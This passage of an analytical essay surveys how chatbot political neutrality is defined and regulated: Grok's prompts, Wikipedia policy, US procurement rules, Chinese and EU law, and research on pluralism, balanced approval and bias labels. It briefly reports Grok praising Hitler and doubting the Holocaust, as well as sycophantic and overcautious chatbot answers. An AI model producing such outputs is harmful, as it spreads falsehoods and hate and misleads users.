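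xAI's rule about credibility is unusually plain, and many people would reject it. It also gives Grok no way to tell which parties to an argument it can ignore, even when some of them deny that the Holocaust happened. Someone who discounts newspapers has to rely on something else, and xAI didn't say what deserves more trust.

Another line told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI deleted the line within days, after Grok praised Hitler in public posts. The company later blamed the posts on outdated instructions that a code change had accidentally restored. If that is right, anyone who studied only the published prompt would have missed the instructions that caused the posts.

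In October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that Grok writes, partly by adapting Wikipedia articles. Readers can suggest corrections, which Grok accepts or rejects. Musk said the goal was the truth, the whole truth and nothing but the truth. When Grokipedia launched, xAI had not published rules on sources as detailed as Wikipedia's, so readers had to infer from the citations which sources Grok treated as reliable.

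Wikipedia's "neutral point of view" policy, which its volunteers have argued about for more than twenty years, requires an article to represent the significant views in reliable sources. Each view gets space in proportion to its prominence in those sources, regardless of how many readers or editors hold it. An article about the Earth therefore doesn't need a section for people who think it is flat. This makes neutrality relative to a set of sources that editors choose. They usually prefer scholarly work and established news organisations, and in 2017 they decided that the *Daily Mail* was generally unreliable. Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia, argues that its lists of disfavoured sources shut out conservative views.

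When reliable sources conflict, editors are supposed to report who holds which view instead of deciding which is right. Editors who disagree with each other argue on a public page. Under these rules, the officer's figure of 12 deaths in the village that colonial troops attacked in 1890 could easily enter an article, but the descendants' figure of more than 200 would have to wait until a reliable publisher printed it. Critics who think this is unfair to oral tradition can identify the rule responsible and propose a change.

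### The American order against "woke AI"

*Executive Order 14319*, which President Trump signed on July 23, 2025, requires federal agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires models to be nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers also may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs unless the user prompts them or can readily find them.

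Trump's order doesn't define reliable information, name any experts, or rank its two principles, which could conflict. Its opening section lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that displace the commitment to truth when incorporated into AI. Suppose an official asks a chatbot whether American employers treat job applicants differently by race. Researchers have tested this by sending out matched applications under different names, and a truthful answer would report what they found. Reporting an experiment isn't adopting a dogma, but a cautious vendor might prefer its chatbot to be vague.

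A model that unintentionally leans left because of its training text wouldn't break the rule against intentionally encoding judgments. Audits of political slant measure outputs, so they can show that a model leans but not that its developer intended it to.

The order is also more permissive about disclosed opinions than its title, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, suggests. It required the budget office to let vendors meet the neutrality principle by being open about a model's ideological judgments, for example by disclosing its system prompt or evaluations. Read literally, this lets a vendor sell a chatbot with firm political commitments as long as the vendor discloses them. That is close to what Murray-Rust and colleagues mean by positionality, although they would also want to know who chose the commitments and from what position.

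### What vendors have to show

Russell Vought, the director of the budget office, issued the detailed guidance on December 11, 2025, as memorandum M-26-04. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, restates both principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask every vendor of a language model for at least four things:

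- a policy on acceptable uses
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarises training, known risks and test scores
- tutorials or other help for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles

None of these has to include a measurement of political bias. An agency that wants more assurance can ask for the results and methods of bias tests, including tests that pair requests from opposite political sides. It can also ask for system prompts that tell the model what to do when reliable information is contradictory or open to interpretation, and for details of what the content filters block. Vought set no pass mark for any test, so an agency with all the recommended documents would still have to decide for itself how much bias is too much.

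Vought recognised that the relevance of each principle depends on how a system is used. In a footnote, he gave the example of a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, for which truth-seeking will probably be more relevant than ideological neutrality. He also suggested that public-facing chatbots may need more documentation. The memo doesn't apply to national security systems, and it expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

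### How agencies have applied the principles

Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing rules. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers dated May 8, includes a clause for their contracts. Under that clause, a system's default behaviour must not systematically favour or disfavour "any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". This definition is symmetrical because it names no dogma, and it covers systematic favouritism whether or not anybody intended it. Both features make it much easier to test than the order's wording.

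The clause also requires too much if read literally. A system that says astronauts landed on the moon disfavours the viewpoint that they didn't, but the same contract requires factual answers. The clause makes sense only if "viewpoint" means something like a position on a question that the facts leave open, and the department doesn't say this. The department's letter also defines bias as "systematic prejudice or unfairness". Under that definition, as under Friedman and Nissenbaum's, longer answers for one party wouldn't be enough to show bias.

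Contractors must test for ideological, demographic and viewpoint bias on sets of questions that the government approves, including paired prompts where feasible. They must recheck compliance every year and fix any material bias at their own expense. If they don't, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system or end the contract. For now, the department has excluded its management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run most of its national laboratories, because the policy is difficult to apply to research.

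The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies use, rewrote its clause twice. The first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), named DEI as a dogma again and dropped the order's exception for judgments that a user asks for. It also allowed the government to test a system with its own benchmarks and keep them secret, so a vendor could have failed a bias test without learning the standard.

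The law firm Crowell & Moring reported in *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) that GSA's next draft, from June, removed the reference to DEI but kept the two principles. Under the draft, contractors would also receive written notice of any violation and enough information to understand why the government had found one. Contractors still objected. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of government suppliers, argued in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that companies that merely use or adapt somebody else's model cannot generally guarantee its neutrality. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that others complained of vague definitions, including that of "unbiased AI principles".

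The final clause drops most of the neutrality requirement, including the ban on partisan or ideological judgments. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that contractors must make "reasonable efforts" to have a model prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity when users ask for facts or analysis, and that the model must acknowledge uncertainty.

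| Text | Date | What it requires on neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order (White House) | July 2025 | No manipulation in favour of dogmas "such as DEI"; no intentional partisan judgments unless the user prompts them or can readily find them |
| Budget-office memo (Vought) | December 2025 | The same, without naming DEI |
| First purchasing draft (GSA) | March 2026 | DEI named again; no exception for judgments the user asks for |
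| Energy contracts (Department of Energy) | May 2026 | No systematic favour or disfavour to any party, ideology or viewpoint by default |
| Second purchasing draft (Crowell & Moring) | June 2026 | No favouring of ideological dogmas; DEI not named |
| Final purchasing clause (Will) | October 2026 | No general duty of neutrality, but the government may test for bias |

The suppliers complained partly because they don't control the models they resell. The government has also kept the right to test for bias, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses, and can suspend a model at any time. This history is therefore not an official admission that nobody can define neutrality. Contractors must report within seven days any change that materially increases output bias. They can't tell whether bias has increased without a standard to measure it against, so the reporting rule raises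 again the question that GSA took out of the general duty.

The clause took effect on October 19 and covers purchases in which a language model is a material feature, according to a law firm's alert, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). Will reports in *‘Hallelujah’* (2026) that some critics of the drafts were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice.

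### Defenders and critics of the American rules

Defenders of Trump's order can say that the government is only acting as a customer. The order says that the government should be hesitant to regulate private AI products, and because agencies serve citizens of every party, it is reasonable for them to want nonpartisan tools. In the order's best example, an image generator changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders, which is a plain factual error that people can recognize without a theory of neutrality.

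Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) says the memo reads much like the government's usual approach to high-risk contracts and uses "woke" only when giving the order's title. It also reports that David Sacks, then the administration's AI adviser, had described the order as aimed mainly at DEI. Both descriptions can be accurate, because Vought turned a partisan complaint into fairly ordinary contracting guidance. A vendor that had read the order would still know which kind of bias the administration cared about most.

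Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy supports the stated aims but considers the controls weak. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026), she argues that vendors largely evaluate themselves, that users' complaints usually go to the vendor instead of the government, and that agencies need to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". Self-evaluation is the most serious weakness. By Antony's test, a company that will lose a contract if it reports bias shouldn't be the one looking for bias. The Energy Department's use of government-approved questions helps somewhat, although the contractor still runs the tests.

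Hickok also argues that a language model has no mechanism for determining what is true. This objection is weaker because an agency can still count a model's errors. She also says that bias is inherent in the data and design of every AI system, yet she wants the government to cancel contracts with vendors that can't supply "neutral and unbiased" products. If she means the same thing by "bias" in both cases, the government couldn't buy from any vendor.

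Hickok's case against Grok doesn't depend on that argument. She reports that a coalition of civil society groups, including her own, warned the budget office that Grok had generated text casting doubt on the Holocaust's death toll and repeating claims of a white genocide in South Africa. Those are failures of truth-seeking under any definition of neutrality. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, had told senators that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh", but Grok was still in wide federal use in March 2026. Hickok doesn't report that any other vendor had been punished either, so her evidence suggests weak enforcement more than political favouritism.

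### China and the European Union

Vought's memo lets agencies ask a vendor how it has changed a model to satisfy other governments. Kraus (2025), in *OMB Releases Guidance on Trump’s ‘Woke AI’ Executive Order*, notes that this includes American states as well as foreign countries. A vendor that sells its chatbot in China, for example, could be asked what it changed to satisfy the Chinese government.

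China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services for the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values". They prohibit content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or undermine national unity. They also require steps to prevent discrimination and make answers more accurate. Regulators don't present the measures as neutral between the Communist Party and its critics.

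Tests based on a written standard do measure compliance with that standard. In 2024 China's cybersecurity standards committee told developers to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and to make sure that at least 90% of sampled answers were acceptable. A model also had to refuse at least 95% of questions from a list it should refuse, and no more than 5% from a list it should answer. An auditor who disagrees with the standard could run these tests and get the same percentages. A high score shows only that the chatbot complies. A chatbot that refuses to discuss the killings in Beijing in June 1989 may meet the standard while leaving its users ignorant of what happened.

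The European Union's AI Act instead relies on discrimination law and on each system's intended purpose. Developers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, must examine their data for biases that could endanger people's health or safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. The data must also represent the people and places the system is meant for. Danks and London's self-driving car, trained only in Pittsburgh, would fail such a requirement.

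People who oppose discrimination law will not find this standard neutral, but they can read it, and courts can settle what it means. It is much less useful for judging ordinary conversation. Software meant to influence how people vote counts as high-risk, but a general chatbot doesn't become high-risk just by answering questions about politics. A chatbot that devotes most of an answer about abortion to one side probably breaks none of the Act's rules on bias.

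## Proposed substitutes for a neutral standard

Under many of these written rules, a chatbot should be neutral or objective. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no chatbot can be politically neutral, but that developers should still try to come close. Other researchers propose different goals, such as covering more viewpoints, winning approval from opposing groups or telling users which way a system leans.

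### Why perfect neutrality may be impossible

Fisher and colleagues define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. They argue that this idea rests on values, such as tolerance and civility, that some people reject. The centre of the political spectrum isn't neutral either, because moderates also hold political views. Staying silent tends to help whichever side is already stronger. Nobody can be sure whether an action was neutral, because its consequences are uncertain and people's intentions are hidden. The text and human raters used to train chatbots also have biases. Because a chatbot's output is partly random, even one that is neutral on average can give a slanted answer.

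Some of these arguments are weaker than others. A chatbot can describe a dispute without siding with the moderates, and something that is hard to check may still exist. The argument about silence is stronger, because treating two sides alike can still affect them unequally. If a country stops trading with two neighbours that are at war, for example, the one that relied more on its grain will suffer more.

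As Dai and Xiao recount, the philosopher John Rawls distinguished between neutrality of procedure, aim and effect. A state is neutral in aim if it doesn't set out to favour any particular view of how people should live, and neutral in effect if its policies don't make any such view more or less popular. Rawls thought neutrality of effect was impossible. For example, schools that teach children about their rights will probably make some strict religious communities less attractive to them. But he thought a just state could be neutral in aim, at least between views that respect other people's rights. Likewise, a company could accept that its chatbot will change some people's opinions and still try not to favour a political party.

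Fisher and colleagues base their proposal on an idea from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote in 1986 that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". A country that sells grain to one side in a war is less neutral than one that sells to neither, but more neutral than one that sends troops.

Deleting an insult to one party makes an answer more neutral wherever perfect neutrality lies, just as people could tell hotter from colder long before anybody knew where absolute zero was. Other edits can be judged only by someone who knows roughly where perfect neutrality lies. If an answer gives the left 60% of its space and an editor cuts that to 50%, the new answer is closer to neutral only if the neutral share is below 55%. So the objection that an answer can't get closer to a neutral point that doesn't exist is only partly right. Sanger, who also accepts that neutrality comes in degrees, thinks perfect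 neutrality between all cultures and historical eras is probably impossible in practice. That still allows for what Phillips-Brown calls local neutrality, for example between two parties in one country.

### Eight approximations

Fisher and colleagues describe eight techniques, which Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025) later presented to policymakers.

| Level | Technique | What happens | Main cost |
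|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Refusal | The chatbot declines to answer | The user gets no help |
| Answer | Avoidance | The chatbot gives related information instead | The choice of information can hint at an opinion |
| Answer | Reasonable pluralism | The chatbot presents every reasonable viewpoint | Long answers; weak views may look strong |
| Answer | Output transparency | The chatbot takes a side and says so | The slant may still persuade people |
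| System | Uniform neutrality | The chatbot treats all users and comparable topics alike | No personalisation |
| System | Reflective neutrality | The chatbot mirrors the user's politics | Users hear less from the other side |
| System | System transparency | The developer publishes the system's leanings | The leanings remain |
| Market | Neutrality through diversity | Chatbots with different leanings compete | Users may get contradictory answers |

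No chatbot could use all eight at once. If it mirrors each user's politics, for instance, it can't also treat all users alike.

Formal definitions make the gaps easier to see. Let M(x) be a system's output for the question x. Uniform neutrality requires

M(x | K) ≈ M(x | L),

where K and L are two different sets of information about the user or the topic. A chatbot that recommended the same party to everybody would satisfy this for users, so uniform neutrality rules out unequal treatment but not slant. Reasonable pluralism requires

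M(x) = {y₁, y₂, …, yₘ},

where the y's are all the reasonable viewpoints. The formula can't show which viewpoints those are.

Neutrality through diversity requires the variance of different systems' outputs to exceed some threshold k. Suppose five chatbots are scored from −2 (left) to 2 (right). If they score −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, the variance is 2. If four score −2 and one scores 2, the variance is 2.56. The lopsided market therefore counts as more diverse, although most people in it would be using a left-wing chatbot.

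Fisher and colleagues also tested which techniques ten models used. On questions of political opinion, where the researchers wanted reasonable pluralism, GPT-4o gave several viewpoints 99.3% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 98.0%. DeepSeek R1 did so 69.1% of the time and took a side in another 20.8% of its answers. All of these models are now old.

GPT-4o assigned the labels, including those for its own answers. Two people checked 15 answers in each category and agreed with its labels 75% of the time on average, with 84% agreement on political opinions and 50% on human rights. Even a correct label shows only that an answer contained more than one viewpoint, not whether it contained the right ones or treated them fairly. GPT-4o could therefore score 99.3% and still have the left-wing slant that audits have found.

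The results on the human rights questions depend on what counts as "reasonable". The researchers took 48 statements from the United Nations' declaration of human rights and decided that a model should simply endorse them, because there was little or no debate about them. Claude gave several viewpoints on 68.8% of these questions and a direct answer to only 8.3%, so it looked overcautious. But the declaration includes a right to paid holidays, and some philosophers deny that this is a human right. By those philosophers' standard, Claude was right to mention the disagreement, and the direct answers were slanted.

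### Counting the viewpoints in an answer

Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to build AI for people whose values differ. Its researchers distinguish three goals. A model can include every reasonable view in one answer, adopt whichever view the user requests, or give each view as often as people in some population hold it. They call the first goal Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of opinions people consider acceptable in public debate.

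Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured it by asking people whether they felt represented. They recruited 1,208 Americans and used 60 questions and eight models. Participants wrote down their own opinions, voted on one another's, and rated from 1 to 5 how well each model's answer represented them. The researchers grouped people who voted alike and treated each group as a viewpoint. An answer covered a viewpoint if the group's average rating was at least 4. Then

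coverage = viewpoints covered / viewpoints found.

They found six viewpoints on gun control. An answer that covered only two of them, stricter laws (favoured by 61% of participants) and a mixed position (held by 5%), would score 0.33, or 0.66 if each viewpoint were weighted by its number of supporters. Neither score is neutral between large and small groups. The unweighted score gives a view held by 5% as much weight as one held by 61%, while the weighted score drops by only 0.05 if an answer leaves out the smaller view.

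The models' average scores were between 0.35 and 0.41. Counting a viewpoint as covered when any of the eight models covered it would raise the score to only 0.69. These figures are much lower than the 98% and 99% in Fisher and colleagues' test. The two tests used different models and questions. They also used different measures, and an answer can easily contain two viewpoints while leaving out those of many readers.

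Poole-Dayan and colleagues also report that models with higher coverage tended to seem more politically slanted to readers (a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and perceived neutrality). This might be because a bland, centrist answer can seem neutral while omitting minority views. But with only seven models compared, a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues use a definition in which an answer is reasonable if it has "suggestive, but inconclusive, evidence" or if "significant swaths of the population" would accept it. Under the second criterion, a falsehood counts as reasonable if enough people believe it. They avoid most of this problem by asking about values, but a chatbot can't limit its users to such questions. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, adds that a benchmark's makers need to record which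 people judged a view reasonable, because that determines whose standard of reasonableness the benchmark measures. For example, a view of gun ownership that is ordinary in Texas might be considered unreasonable in Japan.

A model that covers many viewpoints in a test may cover fewer in ordinary use. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) compared models' answers with the claims people made in real online discussions, and found that the answers covered fewer of those claims when the user revealed a belief.

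### Equity Bias

Lockwood (2026), in *Equity Bias*, proposes deliberately adding more bias to AI systems, from more perspectives. Lockwood considers it impossible to remove bias and would instead make it open and contestable. This view draws on the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer, who held that all understanding starts from prior assumptions. Developers would find out whose knowledge a system already contains, design it with the people it affects, and let those people demand changes after its release. For example, a tool for preventing domestic abuse might recommend calling the police, and survivors could point out when that would endanger someone.

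That is good advice for designing a tool, but how the method excludes bad perspectives is less clear. An abuser's views on domestic violence are also a perspective, and one that designers might otherwise overlook. Lockwood doesn't claim that every perspective is equally relevant, and says that a system should keep society's bias against human trafficking. But that bias is easy to keep because hardly anyone disputes it. For harder cases, Lockwood calls it a "core challenge" to decide which knowledge applies without going back to "exclusionary criteria", and offers no rule for doing so. Any rule for leaving something out is an exclusionary criterion, so designers who leave anything out by rule are using one even if they don't state it.

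Many of Lockwood's examples already depend on an ordinary standard. Software that misdiagnoses liver disease in women twice as often as in men is faulty because the diagnoses are wrong. Lockwood would also compare predictions of disease outbreaks with what happens, which tests accuracy. A perspective would pass this test if it improved the predictions and fail if it made them worse, regardless of who held it.

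Nobody has yet tested the framework as a whole. Lockwood argues that social media can give earlier warning of dengue fever than official records, but the study Lockwood cites combined official case counts with estimates of people's movements from social media. It supports using more kinds of data, but provides little evidence on whether developers should trust local people's reports more.

### Agreement between opponents

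Another approach is to let people choose, but to count agreement between opponents for more than the total number of votes. Community Notes, on the social network X, works this way. Volunteers write notes that correct posts or add context, and other volunteers rate them. Until March 2022 a simple majority decided which notes were helpful. Now a note needs support from people who usually disagree. The system predicts each rating as

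average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

If only one side likes a note, the last term accounts for its good ratings, so those ratings add little to its helpfulness score. Suppose 80% of raters are on the left and 20% are on the right. Note A appeals to 90% of the left and 10% of the right, while note B appeals to 70% of each. Note A has more support overall (74% against 70%), but the new system would rank note B higher.

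Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, found that the change reduced polarization. X announced the new rule publicly and on the screen where volunteers rate notes, so some of the effect may come from what volunteers thought X wanted. The method's designers also have to decide which disagreements matter. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X's official version places each viewpoint on a single line, to avoid reading too much into limited data. That may suit a country with two parties, but it could miss an important division in a country divided by both religion and class. One side can also keep an accurate note hidden by refusing to rate it helpful.

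Developers can use similar methods to choose a chatbot's rules. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a model on the ones that won agreement across groups. That model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own principles, but Poole-Dayan and colleagues point out that nobody directly tested whether it represented more viewpoints.

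The method of counting affects which principles win. Say that 60 participants belong to group A and 40 to group B. Everyone in A approves of one statement and nobody in B does, while half of each group approves of another. The first statement wins by 60 approvals to 50. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) instead scores a statement by

min(p_A, p_B),

the approval rate in whichever group likes it less. The first statement then scores 0 and the second 0.5. This rule can reward vagueness, because both groups may approve of "AI should be fair" and mean different things by it.

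*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) compares such rules with one called justified representation, under which no large group that agrees on something goes completely unrepresented. If the organisers choose five statements for 100 people, any 20 who all approve of the same statement count as a large group, and at least one of them must approve of something on the final list. This protects minorities better than counting total approvals, but the list may contain principles that contradict each other. Somebody also has to choose the rule before the public is consulted and decide which public to ask, since a thousand Americans would be a poor stand-in for users in Nigeria.

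### Equal approval as a definition of neutrality

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes that agreement between opponents can also serve as a definition of neutrality. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests a version of this idea. Its method first rules out any answer if another answer would get more approval from one side and no less from the other. From the rest, it chooses the answer with the smallest gap between the two sides' approval.

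The researchers used 20 disputed American policies and 200 questions based on real Reddit posts. Five models gave their default answers to each question. GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced answer containing a short paragraph from each side and a sentence about trade-offs. 7,434 Americans rated answers without knowing which model had written them. On the researchers' scale, 0 is strong disapproval, 0.5 is neither approval nor disapproval, and 1 is strong approval.

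| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The balanced answer came closest to the definition on 60% of the issues. Approval fell surprisingly little when people got a balanced answer instead of one that took their side, although the balanced answer's rating of 0.68 is slightly below plain approval (0.75). Grok's default answers divided the two sides as little as the balanced ones did, but both sides liked them less.

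This definition provides a zero point for measuring degrees of neutrality, and anybody can find it with a survey. But it works only if both sides are equally easy to please. If conservatives distrusted AI so much that they rated every answer 0.1 lower, equal approval would require an answer that favoured them. The nearly equal ratings for balanced answers suggest that this wasn't a serious problem here. It could become one if companies trained chatbots on such ratings, because either side could then shift the answers in its favour by complaining more.

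Stray and colleagues also have to decide which positions to include. They suggest including any position that enough people hold, whatever its merits, with exceptions such as incitement to violence. They answer the worry about truth by predicting that people will object to misleading arguments, which would push chatbots towards accuracy. People probably will object to the other side's misleading arguments, but they may be less strict about their own side's. The study doesn't test this because it covers only questions of value.

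### Telling users about a bias

Those who prefer to speak of a system's positionality recommend that companies disclose the biases they can't remove. Fisher and colleagues propose a "political nutrition label" that would show where a system stands on several scales, such as economic and social policy, and what is known about its training text and raters. Because biases differ between places, each country and language could have its own label. But someone has to choose the scales and their midpoints. Fisher and colleagues worry that a government in charge of the label could require a score for how much a model supports the country's leader.

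General labels seem to do little. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 94.6% of people who saw a political message labeled as written by AI believed the label, but the message was about as persuasive as without one. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested warnings about chatbots that flatter their users. Detailed warnings changed people's view of the chatbot, but no warning reliably made them less likely to be swayed by its advice.

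A warning about a specific political slant had a much larger effect. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT try to talk 2,144 Americans out of an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some Republicans first read a warning that ChatGPT's training text leaned left, and some Democrats read that it leaned right.

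| Warning | Average fall in agreement with the belief (0–4 scale) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.20 |
| Training text leans against the participant's party | 0.93 |
| The same, with details of the OpenAI chief executive's political ties | 0.86 |

The strongest warning made ChatGPT 28% less persuasive. The share of people who completely gave up the belief fell from 34% to 22%. A general warning that AI systems can be biased had no detectable effect.

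So disclosure can change a chatbot's influence, at least when people are told it has a slant they dislike. But the warnings made members of both parties resist arguments for the consensus among economists, even though the two parties were warned of opposite slants. A good label would help people discount slanted claims and still accept accurate ones, but the participants mostly argued back more. The experiment doesn't show how a warning works when the chatbot's argument really is slanted, or when the slant is towards the reader's own party, where a label might even make the chatbot more persuasive.

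### One question about abortion

Suppose an American asks a chatbot whether abortion should be legal. The proposals lead to different answers, and each still needs an assumption that somebody could dispute.

| Proposal | Likely answer | Assumption it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | None | Silence doesn't help either side much |
| Mirroring the user | Whatever the user already thinks | The chatbot can tell what that is, and agreeing does no harm |
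| Competing chatbots | Depends on the chatbot | People will compare several |
| Covering reasonable views | Always legal, legal up to a time limit, legal only in emergencies, never legal | A rule for which views are reasonable |
| Equity Bias | Includes people whom other answers overlook, such as women who have had abortions | A way to decide whose experience is relevant |
| Public deliberation | Follows a rule that a public panel chose | The right public and the right way to count its votes |
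| Equal approval | One paragraph from each side | The right list of sides, equally easy to please |
| Disclosure | Takes a side and says so | A scale for measuring the lean, and readers who can correct for it |

Equal approval has been harder to reach on abortion than on most issues. Stray and colleagues found that replacing an answer that argued against legal abortion with a balanced one reduced approval among opponents of legal abortion by 26%, compared with less than 10% on the average issue. They attribute large drops like this one to people disapproving of any answer that includes the other side.

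If the user then asks whether abortion causes breast cancer, a chatbot that included every widely held belief, or looked for the answer both sides liked best, might present the question as open, even though large studies have found that abortion doesn't cause breast cancer. Developers who adopted either proposal would therefore also need a rule like Hall's for questions that the evidence settles.
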